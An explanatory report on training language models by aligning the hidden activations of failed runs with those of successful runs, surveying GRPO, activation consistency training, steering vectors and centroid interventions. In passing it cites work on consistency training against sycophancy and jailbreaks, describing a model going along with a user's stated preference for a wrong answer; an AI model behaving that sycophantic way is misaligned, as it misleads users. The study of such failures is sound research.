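# Training language models by aligning internal activations across successful and failed runs

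## What does it mean to align activations across successful and failed runs?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts at the same problem produce different texts, and only some end in the right answer. Training by activation alignment compares the vectors of numbers that the model computed during a successful attempt and a failed one, then adjusts the model to bring the vectors from the failed attempt closer to those from the successful one. The method assumes that the model already has the ability to solve the problem but doesn't use it reliably. The usual reason for this assumption, given in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026), is that a model that gets a problem wrong will often get it right when sampled repeatedly.

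### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at each position in the text. An attention step brings in information from that position and the earlier ones, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes the position by itself. Both add their output to the vector that was already there. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) writes the computation at layer $l$ and position $i$ as

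$$a_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\le i}^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(a_i^{(l)})\big)$$

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer an output matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities from which the model draws the next token.

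The equations imply that a change to a hidden state at one layer affects every later layer at that position and, through attention, later positions. They also imply that a hidden state depends on all the text before it, so once two attempts diverge in wording, their hidden states differ from there on, even if the difference has nothing to do with success.

A run, or rollout, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the last token. In reinforcement learning terms, which Russo (2026) applies to language models in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, the "state" is the text so far, the "action" is the next token, and the "policy" is the model's rule for choosing tokens. A hidden state, by contrast, is a vector the model computes from that text.

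### From a run to a reward

A verifier automatically checks the outcome of a run, for example by comparing an answer with the known answer to a maths problem or by running unit tests on a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a run $y$ on prompt $x$ a reward $R(x,y)$ of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. It changes the model's weights to raise the expected reward.

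The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model produces a group of runs, and GRPO scores each run against the others in its group. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, give the score, called the advantage, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

with $r_i$ the reward of run $i$, $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four runs out of ten succeed. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each successful run gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failed run about −0.82. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first group and lowers it for those in the second. If all ten runs fail, or all ten succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from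 that prompt.

DAPO, the variant that Wang and colleagues build on, keeps this advantage. Its loss multiplies $A_i$ by the ratio of the run's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and clips that ratio so that pushing it past set bounds in a single update doesn't improve the loss further. DAPO also raises the upper bound, filters out groups in which every run got the same reward, and weights all tokens equally in the loss so that long runs count in proportion to their length.

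In every variant, the six failed runs in the example all receive −0.82, even though one may have slipped in the last line of arithmetic and another may have misread the question. The main criticism of GRPO in *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is that it penalises all failed runs equally, however close they came to succeeding, and penalises the correct steps within them too. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point by distinguishing *whether* a run succeeded from *how*. It also reports that the model's uncertainty at critical tokens fell during training in both correct and incorrect runs, but faster in the incorrect ones, until the model was more confident in its wrong choices than in its right ones.

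Another problem is that GRPO can learn how to continue from a bad position only from the runs it samples there, and few of those succeed. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) reports that runs kept entering failure-prone states at the same rate throughout RL training, and that the success rate from those states rose only in step with overall accuracy.

The negative signal from failed runs is coarse but still useful. In the ablations of *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), methods that ignored failed runs became unstable and did consistently worse. Coarseness alone is not a reason to look at activations, because any activation method has to compete with remedies that work entirely in text. For example, Ren and colleagues show the model its own failed attempt, have it try again, and reward the corrections. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this brought the average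 over six maths benchmarks to 64.4%, against 59.8% for plain GRPO.

### The general objective

Activation alignment adds a second term to whatever loss the model is already training on:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, d\Big(h_\theta^{(l)}(\text{failed run}, i),\; \mathrm{sg}\big[h^{(l)}(\text{successful run}, j)\big]\Big)$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, $l$ is the chosen layer, and $i$ and $j$ are the token positions compared in the two runs. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two activations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the successful activation a fixed target, so gradients flow only through the failed one.

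The two most common choices of $d$ are squared distance and a loss based on cosine similarity. Squared distance adds up the squared differences between coordinates, $\|h - t\|^2 = \sum_k (h_k - t_k)^2$. Cosine similarity, $\cos(h,t) = h \cdot t / (\|h\|\,\|t\|)$, measures only the angle between the vectors, from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The loss is then $1 - \cos$. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4) have a cosine of 1 but a squared distance of 16, so the choice matters whenever the length of an activation carries information.

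Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to see the mechanism. Let the failed run's state be $h = (1, 0)$ and the target $t = (0.6, 0.8)$. The squared distance is $0.4^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.80$ and the cosine is 0.60. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to $h$ is $2(h - t) = (0.8, -1.6)$. A step of size 0.25 against it moves the state to

$$(1, 0) - 0.25 \times (0.8, -1.6) = (0.8, 0.4)$$

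where the squared distance has dropped to 0.20 and the cosine has risen to about 0.89. The cosine loss would have pushed differently. By the gradient that Wang and colleagues derive, its pull on $h$ is at right angles to $h$ itself, here along (0, 0.8), and the same step size lands on (1, 0.2), with a cosine of about 0.75. It turns the vector toward the target and makes no attempt to match its length.

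The example also shows what the stop-gradient is for. Without it, the loss changes both vectors, and the same step also moves the successful state from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.4). The two states then match, so the alignment loss is zero, but the successful state has moved halfway toward the failed one.

The arithmetic so far has moved the state directly, but training can only change the weights, which also produce the states for every other input. The simplest example is a layer that multiplies an input vector by a matrix $W$. If $W$ starts as the identity, the failed run's input is (1, 0) and the successful run's is (0.6, 0.8). One gradient step of size 0.25 on $W$ moves the failed state to (0.8, 0.4), as before. It also moves the successful run's state to (0.48, 1.04), even with the stop-gradient in place, because the two inputs overlap and share the matrix. The failed state's squared distance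 is 0.20 from the old target but 0.51 from the state the successful run would now produce. In this linear case, the state for any other input moves in proportion to that input's overlap with the failed run's input, and doesn't move if the two are perpendicular. Deep networks are more complicated, but they have the same kind of side effect, and it can reach prompts unrelated to the failure. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) stores the target from the model's initial weights. This keeps the target fixed, but nothing in the alignment term prevents the model's behaviour on the successful run from changing. Limiting that change depends on the task loss, if there is one, and on keeping the push small.

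### What counts as a pair

The objective leaves open what "failed" and "successful" refer to, and published work fills this in with quite different pairs.

In the literal case, the two runs are attempts at the same problem from the same prompt. A verifier labels each one as successful or failed, and their texts diverge at some sampled token. They may take different routes and differ in length, so the data doesn't determine which position in the failed run corresponds to which position in the successful one. Hidden-Align, the method of Wang and colleagues, compares such attempts just before the final answer, but it aligns successful runs only with each other.

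Activations are easier to align when the two runs start from the same request worded in two ways. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, pairs a clean question with the same question plus a distracting cue, such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer. ACT compares activations over the prompt, before the model writes anything, and the two prompts end in identical tokens, so positions match exactly. "Failure" here means that the model goes along with the cue. The ACT loss doesn't depend on whether the model did so, or on whether the clean prompt leads to a right answer, so the method relies on the assumption that the clean case is better.

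Preference training uses two finished answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method, raises the likelihood of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. The rejected answer need not be wrong, only worse, and neither text has to come from the model being trained. Preference training can use the same underlying prompts as activation alignment. As a baseline for ACT, Irpan and colleagues built DPO pairs from two wordings of each prompt, with the model's answer to the clean prompt preferred and its answer to the altered prompt rejected. DPO compares the probabilities of these texts, whereas ACT compares activations.

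Evidence from one kind of pair applies to another kind only if there is an argument for why it should. Showing that a method works on two prompts with the same last thirty tokens does not test it on freely generated solutions, which require deciding which tokens correspond.

### Neighbouring techniques: steering and imitation

Much of the work that compares activations from successful and failed runs does not train on the comparison. Instead it uses steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) is a typical example. It takes matched pairs of prompts, one that leads the model to correct a false claim and one that leads it to comply, averages the difference between their last-token hidden states at some layer, and adds that average to the residual stream during generation. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*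 (2026) is closer to the subject of this report. It averages the states of correct runs at each reasoning step on grade-school maths problems, and steers a new run back toward that average path when it strays beyond a threshold. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) directly compares successful and failed attempts at the same question at matched phases of the solution, then steers along the resulting directions.

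Steering results are relevant to training because they show whether moving an activation changes the outcome at all. They don't show whether gradient descent can find weights that produce the moved activation without the added vector, and without the side effects of the matrix example. An advantage of steering is that removing the vector restores the original model.

Other methods change the weights but compare only outputs. The simplest is to fine-tune on successful runs and discard the rest, which Russo calls success conditioning. The resulting policy picks each token with the probability it had among successful runs, $\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(A_t = a \mid S_t = s, R = 1)$. Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, but that it can raise it very little. For example, if a policy chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time,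 one round raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The proof is about token probabilities, so its guarantee does not extend to activation matching.

Other output-level methods use a successful solution to guide training on the model's own attempt. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), a copy of the model that has seen the reference solution reads the attempt and supplies a target distribution for each next token. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) draws that extra information from the other runs in the same group. *OPRD* (2026) uses hidden states instead of outputs. A fixed teacher model reads the student's own run, and training matches the student's hidden states to the teacher's. Both models process the same tokens, so no extra step is needed to align positions. But the target is what the teacher computes while reading the student's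 text, which may be a failed attempt, rather than what the student itself computed when it succeeded.

### Has anyone published the literal method?

Apparently no language-model method regresses the activations of failed attempts onto those of successful attempts at the same problem. Nine searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026, with results running to November 2026, found none. The searches did not cover the wider web, including blog posts and code repositories, or unpublished laboratory practice. *Latent-Space Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) may be an exception. It trains a policy that reasons in continuous vectors before a frozen model decodes the answer. Its reward scores the decoded output for correctness and format, which is not activation matching, but the paper would be an example of the method if its contrastive objective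 also draws failed vectors toward correct ones.

The related methods we found each change one part of this approach. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) adds a reward to GRPO for hidden states in a "safe" region, so it targets a property of the content rather than a successful attempt at the task.

Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CoLVR*, do compare attempts, in a model that takes images and text and reasons through a short series of hidden states before answering. Their reward for a run with states $Tr_{\text{now}}$, when the group contains both outcomes, is

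$$R_{\text{latent}} = \frac{e^{s(Tr_{\text{now}},\,Tr_{\text{pos}})/\tau}}{e^{s(Tr_{\text{now}},\,Tr_{\text{pos}})/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(Tr_{\text{now}},\,Tr_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the average cosine similarity at matching positions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $Tr_{\text{pos}}$ comes from one correct attempt, the $Tr_j$ come from the incorrect ones, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward responds. It is high for a run that resembles the correct attempt and not the others. This is a reward and not a regression: the number joins the correctness score inside GRPO, and no gradient pulls a failed state straight at its target. Ding and colleagues chose this on purpose, because they think that forcing states onto a fixed target would suppress exploration. Their full system reached 65.8% on a maze-planning benchmark, against 60.0% for an earlier method that matches hidden states to image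 features, but the contrastive reward is only one of several differences between the two.

The method with the most similar geometry comes from robotics. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on module to push the hidden states of failing robot runs toward a local prototype built from successful ones, while the original policy stays frozen.

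## Do failed runs differ inside the model, and does moving their activations repair them?

A training term that pulls the activations of failed runs toward those of successful ones can help only if the activations differ and later layers act on the difference. Classifiers easily separate the two kinds of run, at least once the run is over. In experiments that move the activations, a large enough change late in the network can turn almost any wrong answer into the right one, but it can produce a different wrong answer about as easily.

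### Reading the outcome from hidden states

Researchers usually look for a difference by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the run succeeded. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, did this for agents, language models that work in a simulated environment by issuing commands and reading the replies. Qwen3-4B attempted each training task 16 times in four environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a small grid world (BabyAI). The probe was linear and used the hidden state at the last token of each attempt, from the middle-to-late layers where the team later steered the model. It distinguished successful from failed attempts with 99.6% accuracy on ALFWorld, 99.5% on BabyAI, 93.4% on ScienceWorld and 88.5% on WebShop.

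These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The run is over by the last token, so a probe could do well just by detecting a final error message or a very long history, since an ALFWorld attempt can last 50 turns. Training data may also have leaked into the test data. Zhao and colleagues balanced the cross-validation folds by outcome, but they don't say whether they kept all 16 attempts at a task in the same fold. If they didn't, the probe could score well by recognising tasks that the model nearly always fails.

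They also compared good and bad steps within a single failed run, and there the accuracy was above 99.6% in every environment. This is less surprising, because a step was labeled bad if it repeated the previous command or triggered an error, and both are easy to see in the text.

A more informative analysis broke the layer-18 states of individual ALFWorld steps into 16 learned directions, and another language model labelled what each direction seemed to track. The direction labelled as declaring the task finished too early was active in 40.0% of steps in failed runs and 8.0% in successful ones. The direction labelled as redundant observation was active in 46.2% and 7.3% of steps, respectively. The direction labelled as planning an initial search was active less often in failed runs (28.4%) than in successful ones (67.1%).

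Run length probably explains part of this. Comparing these rates with the rates over all steps implies that only about 11% of the steps came from successful runs, although Qwen3-4B solved 30.6% of the ALFWorld test tasks without help. So its successful runs are probably much shorter than its failed ones, and an opening move such as planning a search makes up a larger share of a short run.

### Why a readable difference may not be a cause

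A hidden state can show that a run failed without having caused the failure. If an agent has spent 40 turns opening the same cupboard, its hidden state encodes that history. Editing the state to look like the end of a short run wouldn't give the agent the object it is missing.

Another problem with linear classifiers is that their weights can point in a different direction from the average difference between successful and failed states. Suppose the first coordinate of the state is $+1 + n$ in successful runs and $-1 + n$ in failed ones, where $n$ is noise that varies from run to run, and the second coordinate is just $n$. The best linear classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and separates the runs perfectly. Its weight vector is $(1, -1)$, but the average successful state differs from the average failed state by $(2, 0)$. Moving a state along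 the classifier's weights therefore also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to success and which later layers may need for something else.

The difference of averages avoids this problem but also captures everything that correlates with success, including length. To find out whether a difference affects the outcome, an experimenter has to move the state and see whether the outcome changes. The experiment also needs a control that moves the state equally far in a random direction, because any large disturbance changes some outputs, and a few of those changes will be improvements by chance.

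### Moving wrong answers to the right place

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) ran this experiment on short factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. The model answers without writing out any reasoning. This makes the setting much simpler than a maths problem, but also makes clear what the state should contain when the answer is right.

Rana built 2,256 facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that each of 62 answers (countries, cities, languages and sports) recurs across many questions. Four open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered them. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, Rana recorded the residual stream after every layer. The centroid of an answer $a$ at a given layer is the average of the states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of the $n$ questions that the model answered with $a$:

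$$c_a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

If the model wrongly answers "Chile", that question counts toward the Chile centroid. The centroids came from questions about half of the people, towns, films and so on, and all the tests used the other half.

Rana then checked how often a question's state lies nearest to the centroid of the answer the model gave. The distances use rescaled coordinates, because otherwise a few very large ones would determine the result. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 32% after layer 14 and 71% after layer 15, and it peaked at 94% in a later layer. The other models also showed a jump within a single layer, which Rana calls the onset. With shuffled answers the share was 6–8%.

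| Model | Layers | Onset layer | State nearest its own answer's centroid, just before and at onset | Errors corrected by a move at 90% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% → 71% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% → 67% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% → 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% → 74% | 83% |

The centroids don't depend much on how the question leads to the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids from one type of question, such as citizenship, identified the model's answer to other types, such as the country a film comes from, 91% of the time. Removing the directions the model uses to output the answer words made no difference. Rana points out that this doesn't rule out a plan to say the word, because a plan formed mid-network could lie along other directions.

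The centroids also show no activation pattern specific to wrong answers in this setting. Whether the answer is right or wrong, the model's state is near the centroid for the answer it gave. Failed and successful cases differ in which answer they encode, so a probe for failure in general would have to detect some other difference.

For the causal test, Rana took the questions that a model got wrong and changed the state $h$ at one layer to

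$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

where $c_{\text{given}}$ is the centroid of the wrong answer and $c_{\text{right}}$ that of the right one. The model then wrote its reply as usual. There were 121 to 233 such questions per model (those whose wrong answer had a centroid), and Rana tried seven depths from 20% to 90% of the network, one at a time.

At every depth before the onset, the move corrected 0–1% of errors. After the onset, it corrected more errors at greater depths, reaching 83–97% at 90% depth. Moves of the same length in random directions changed the reply in 14–34% of cases but gave the right answer in only 2–4%, so the direction of the move matters.

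The late layers output whichever answer the state encodes, whether or not it is correct. The most important control for training used a third answer, chosen at random from answers of the same kind. Moving the state toward that answer's centroid at 90% of depth produced the answer in 82–95% of cases. Rana also took questions that the models had answered correctly and moved their states toward another answer, and the models switched to it on 68–89% of those questions.

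Rana calls an error a near miss if the model picks the right option when the same question is multiple choice, in at least three of four orderings of the options. Near misses made up more than half of the errors in each of the three larger models, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest. The late move still corrected 83% of that model's errors, so most of the corrected errors were on questions where it showed no sign of knowing the answer. A model this small may also be bad at multiple choice for other reasons. The experimenter supplied the knowledge, since choosing the centroid required knowing the right answer.

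Size alone does not seem to explain why early moves fail. Early moves are smaller because the centroids are closer together in early layers. The full move is only 3–5% of the state's length at 20% of depth, compared with 42–49% at 90%. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size on either side of the onset. At the last depth tested before the onset, a full move of 5–8% of the state's length corrected 0–1% of errors. At the first depth tested at or after the onset, a half move of 6–8% corrected 4–16%.

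A further check on Llama-3.2-1B tested larger moves at earlier layers. At the onset layer, moving the state by 17% of its length corrected 36% of 224 errors. At three earlier layers, a move of that size corrected at most 2%, and a move of 44% corrected at most 4%, no better than a random move. The larger early moves changed up to 28% of the replies, but almost never to the right answer.

Rana tentatively suggests that the answer reaches the last token only at the onset layer, where attention brings it in from earlier tokens, and then overwrites whatever was there. The paper doesn't test this.

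### Which layer could a training target use?

One attempt at a maths problem might end in 41 and another in 42, the right answer. Training could pull the failed run's late-layer state toward the successful run's at the point where the answer begins. If maths answers behave like Rana's countries, the successful run's state mostly encodes "42", so this would teach the model to say 42 at the end of a derivation that leads to 41. That is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the right answer. The training score would go up, but the derivation would still be wrong. Hidden-Align compares successful attempts at about this position.

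Rana's experiment leaves everything before the moved layer unchanged, whereas training with an alignment loss at layer 28 sends gradients into the weights of all the layers up to 28 and, through attention, into the processing of earlier tokens. Training toward a late target could therefore in principle improve the computation that leads to the answer, but it could also produce a shortcut in the last few layers before the target. We can't tell from Rana's experiment which would happen, because it changes no weights.

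Moving the target to an earlier layer at the same token doesn't look promising. In these models, the last token carries only a weak trace of the answer before the onset, and even large changes there don't direct the reply. Earlier research that Rana cites found that models recall a fact in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention then carries it to the end of the prompt. If that is right, an early target for a factual question should be at the subject's name. In a long solution, the analogous place would be the step where the failed run went wrong, before the error affects the rest of the text. No one knows yet whether this analogy holds, because Rana tested neither multi-step reasoning nor open-ended answers.

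Near misses may be the failures that a target can help with. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state in a near miss, and fourth to eighth nearest in other errors. This rank separates the two groups fairly well. A randomly chosen near miss ranks better than a randomly chosen other error 75–82% of the time (the AUC, where 50% is chance). The AUC for the model's confidence in its reply was only 49–66%. The right answer's rank among the model's output probabilities did as well as the centroids, at 77–82%, so telling the groups apart doesn't really require hidden states.

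In a near miss, the model ranks the right answer a close second, which fits the assumption that it has the ability but uses it unreliably. For the other errors, moving the model's internal state toward the right answer means teaching it a new fact, and there is no obvious reason to do that through activations.

It is unclear how far these results generalise. The jump at the onset was 41–52 percentage points for countries, cities and languages but only 7–19 for sports. The sports questions were all of one type, with at most ten possible answers, so Rana can't say whether the smaller jump is due to the kind of word or the small set of answers.

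### Steering with the model's own successes and failures

Rana's move uses a different vector for each pair of answers. Most steering methods add the same vector for a whole benchmark or a group of similar tasks. That vector can't contain the answer to each question, so if it helps, it must be changing something more general.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, build their vector from runs like those in the literal version of activation alignment. The model attempts each training question 8 or 64 times, and a verifier sorts the attempts into correct and incorrect. For each question, Su and colleagues subtract the average last-token activation of the incorrect attempts from that of the correct ones:

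$$\Delta h = \frac{1}{|R^+|}\sum_{r \in R^+} h(q, r) - \frac{1}{|R^-|}\sum_{r \in R^-} h(q, r)$$

They scale each question's difference to length 1, so that no question dominates, and average over questions. If every attempt at a question fails, they use the reference answer in place of a successful attempt. If every attempt succeeds, they skip the question. At test time they add the resulting vector to the output of the MLPs in all layers, but only while the model generates its first token. They choose the vector's strength for each task by grid search on separate questions.

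On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised Qwen3-0.6B from 48.86% to 58.52%. The standard deviation is 5.59 points over two seeds, so the two results are between 8 and 11 points apart. Both are above the baseline, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The same method raised the stronger Qwen3-8B from 92.61% to 92.95%, or about four more problems out of 1,056, but that model had little room left to improve on GSM8K. On the harder MATH500 problems, where it had plenty of room, Qwen3-8B gained 1.7 points with a standard deviation of 1.1.

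The source of the data may matter. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), an older method, also uses a difference of averages, but takes it from ready-made texts that the model reads rather than from its own attempts. CAA had no effect on Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K (48.56%) and lowered Qwen3-8B's to 90.06%. In a more controlled comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, replacing ready-made answers with eight of the model's own attempts per question raised accuracy from 78.5% to 82.7% on a sentiment task and from 34.8% to 36.4% on MATH500, though the MATH500 gain is within the noise.

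The choice of layers also mattered. Steering all layers gave 36.4% on MATH500, while steering only the first five or only the last five gave 32.3% and 33.1%, both slightly below the unsteered 33.6%. A vector that only wrote in the answer should work well in the last layers, as one did in Rana's experiment, but this one doesn't. However, Su and colleagues measure their vector after the run finishes and apply it before the solution starts, so it isn't repairing the state it came from, and it remains unclear what it does change in the run.

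Zhao and colleagues' Neural Procedural Memory is more selective. For a new task, it looks up the eight most similar past tasks, collects their pairs of successful and failed states, and finds the main direction along which the pairs differ. It adds this direction to the residual stream at every generated token, in layers 17 to 19 of the Qwen3 models, and lowers the strength whenever the output probabilities shift too far. When the similar tasks are unusually long, it compares good and bad steps within failed runs instead of comparing whole runs.

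The table compares both methods with the unsteered model and with text added to the prompt to help the model. Su and colleagues add 20 worked examples, and Zhao and colleagues add a written workflow from past tasks.

| Study | Model | Test | Unsteered | Steered | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 48.86 | 58.52 | 46.21 |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.61 | 92.95 | 92.46 |
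| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | MATH500 | 33.59 | 36.41 | 34.19 |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 56.09 | 57.79 | 57.38 |
| Zhao and colleagues | MiniCPM3-4B | Four agent benchmarks | 22.60 | 28.87 | 32.68 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Four agent benchmarks | 28.14 | 31.39 | 34.23 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Four agent benchmarks | 30.63 | 36.32 | 37.90 |

For the agents, written workflows beat steering with every model. Combining the two did best, scoring 1.8 to 4.0 points higher than workflows alone, which suggests that the steering vector supplies something the text doesn't. The published averages have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

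The agent gains are also uneven. With both Qwen3 models, about three quarters of the total improvement came from ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B rose from 39.55% to 56.72%. On ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B fell from 18.40 to 18.20. Zhao and colleagues find that contrasting good and bad steps works well in ALFWorld, where agents tend to get stuck repeating themselves. Breaking a loop is a repair, and it fits the idea that the model has an ability but uses it unreliably. However, it is a narrower achievement than better reasoning, and the rule that defines a bad step directly targets these loops.

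CAA with one fixed vector for the whole benchmark cut Qwen3-4B's average from 28.14 to 16.84, even though that vector also came from contrasting good and bad experience. Zhao and colleagues also found that directions tied to specific procedures, such as systematic searching, grew stronger as they added similar tasks to the pool but faded when the pool became too large. A training method that pulled every failed run toward one global average of successful runs would risk losing this procedure-specific information.

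### Robot policies

The largest steering gains come from robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Many of these policies build on a language model. They are less directly relevant to reasoning, but the experiments sort whole runs by success and failure and include useful controls.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the activations by a matrix instead of adding a vector. The matrix favours directions along which successful runs vary a lot and failed runs don't, and shrinks the others. On a benchmark of ten long household tasks, this raised the success rate of the policy π0.5 from 43% to 80%. That test used an early training checkpoint because the finished policy almost never failed on the benchmark. On a kitchen benchmark, another policy, GR00T N1.5, improved from 59% to 75% without being set back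 to an early checkpoint. A matrix with random directions and the same amount of shrinking gave a success rate of 58%.

The random control is less reassuring on a third benchmark of 26 tabletop tasks. π0.5 averaged 58% unsteered, 80% with COAST and 55% with random directions. On the ten tasks the paper lists individually, mostly ones where the policy did poorly, random directions raised the average from 36% to 61%, while COAST reached 79%. Random directions must therefore have lowered success considerably on the other 16. Each steered figure is the best of several settings over 15 attempts, which inflates all the steered results. Even so, where a policy is failing, much of the gain may come from disturbing its activations in any direction.

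Miao and colleagues took four tasks that another policy, π0-FAST, failed in all 16 attempts. With no successes to learn from, they only suppressed the directions typical of failure. The policy then succeeded in six of 16 attempts (38%) on one task (turning a dial), two (12%) on another, one (6%) on a third and none on the fourth. These results are again from the best of several settings. They were compared with no steering, not with random steering, so it isn't clear how much the failure directions contributed.

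*RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu et al., 2026) is closer to the language-model methods. It trains linear classifiers to tell successful states from failing ones, then adds a classifier's weight vector to the activations. Over 15 tasks with unfamiliar scenes or layouts, this raised π0.5's success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%. Adding a random direction instead gave 44.0%.

The result is hard to interpret because the direction of the correction varies by task. The weight vector points toward failure by the paper's equations, so one would expect to subtract it. Lei and colleagues chose the sign by trial for each task, and in six of the 15 they added the vector, which moves the state closer to what the classifier labels a failure. These six tasks include three of the four largest gains, such as putting milk in a basket, which rose from 19.3% to 72.7%. The researchers' explanation is that the vector tracks some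 factor the task needs in the right amount, and that a failing policy may have too little or too much of it.

The two-coordinate example suggests another possibility, that some components of the classifier's weights only help predict the outcome. Lei and colleagues warn that a direction that predicts failure may not control it. Steering along the difference of averages reached 62.6% at the same places in the network, so the result is evidence against taking the direction from a probe and assuming that the success side is the right way to steer, but not against pulling states toward success in general.

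In one task steering changed the states without changing the outcome. For putting ketchup in a basket, some steered runs that failed had states in regions which otherwise only successful runs occupied, and the success rate stayed at 84.7%. (The evidence is a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.)

Lei and colleagues also tested whether a vector from one version of a task would work in another version. When putting a bowl on a plate, the robot tended to fumble the grasp in both versions, and a vector from one raised success in the other from 62% to 86%. When putting alphabet soup in a basket, the robot had confused the soup with butter in one version and with salad dressing in the other, and reusing a vector lowered success from about 59% to 46%.

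## Which activation in a failed run should match which in a successful one?

Training on pairs of attempts usually requires matching individual positions. Steering methods avoid this by averaging hidden states over many runs or reading them at one fixed token. Two attempts at the same problem share the prompt and perhaps a few opening tokens. Once they diverge, position 200 in one attempt has no natural counterpart in the other.

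### Two solutions to one problem

Suppose pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks 5, and the question is how much 4 pens and 6 notebooks cost together. A successful run writes "4 × 3 = 12, 6 × 5 = 30, 12 + 30 = 42". A failed run starts with the notebooks and gets the pens wrong: "6 × 5 = 30, 4 × 3 = 7, 30 + 7 = 37". If every number, symbol and comma is one token, both runs have 17 tokens, and matching by position pairs their results like this:

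| Position | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 (pens) | 30 (notebooks) |
| 11 | 30 (notebooks) | 7 (pens, wrong) |
| 17 | 42 (total) | 37 (total, wrong) |

At position 5, the loss would pull a correct state toward one for a different quantity. At position 11, where the failed run mistakenly gives 7, the target is the cost of the notebooks. At position 17, both runs give a total, but 37 is the correct sum of 30 and 7, so the loss would work against correct addition. The 7 should be matched with the 12 at position 5 of the successful run, which requires knowing that both numbers represent the cost of the pens.

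Differences in length make this worse. If the failed run opened with "Notebooks first:", every later token would shift by three positions, and the 42 would be paired with a plus sign.

Even the correctly matched activation is an imperfect target, because the 12 comes right after the question, while the 7 comes after the notebook calculation. Training one activation to match the other would also change whatever the model has stored about the work done so far.

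### Fixed positions, averages and relative progress

Some methods avoid the problem by comparing only positions that clearly correspond. ACT uses the identical tokens at the end of two prompts, and Hidden-Align uses one marked position just before the final answer. Neither method pairs the steps of the solution. A centroid, like those Rana used, replaces the single partner run with an average over many runs, but someone still has to choose a position where the states play the same role in all of them.

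Matching by relative progress covers the whole solution. *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a failed and a successful run at 16 evenly spaced points from the first token to the last, whatever their lengths. This lines up the first and last tokens, but not the order of the steps between them. In the version with the three extra tokens, the wrong 7 comes about two thirds of the way through the failed run, so it would be matched with the comma after the 30 in the successful run.

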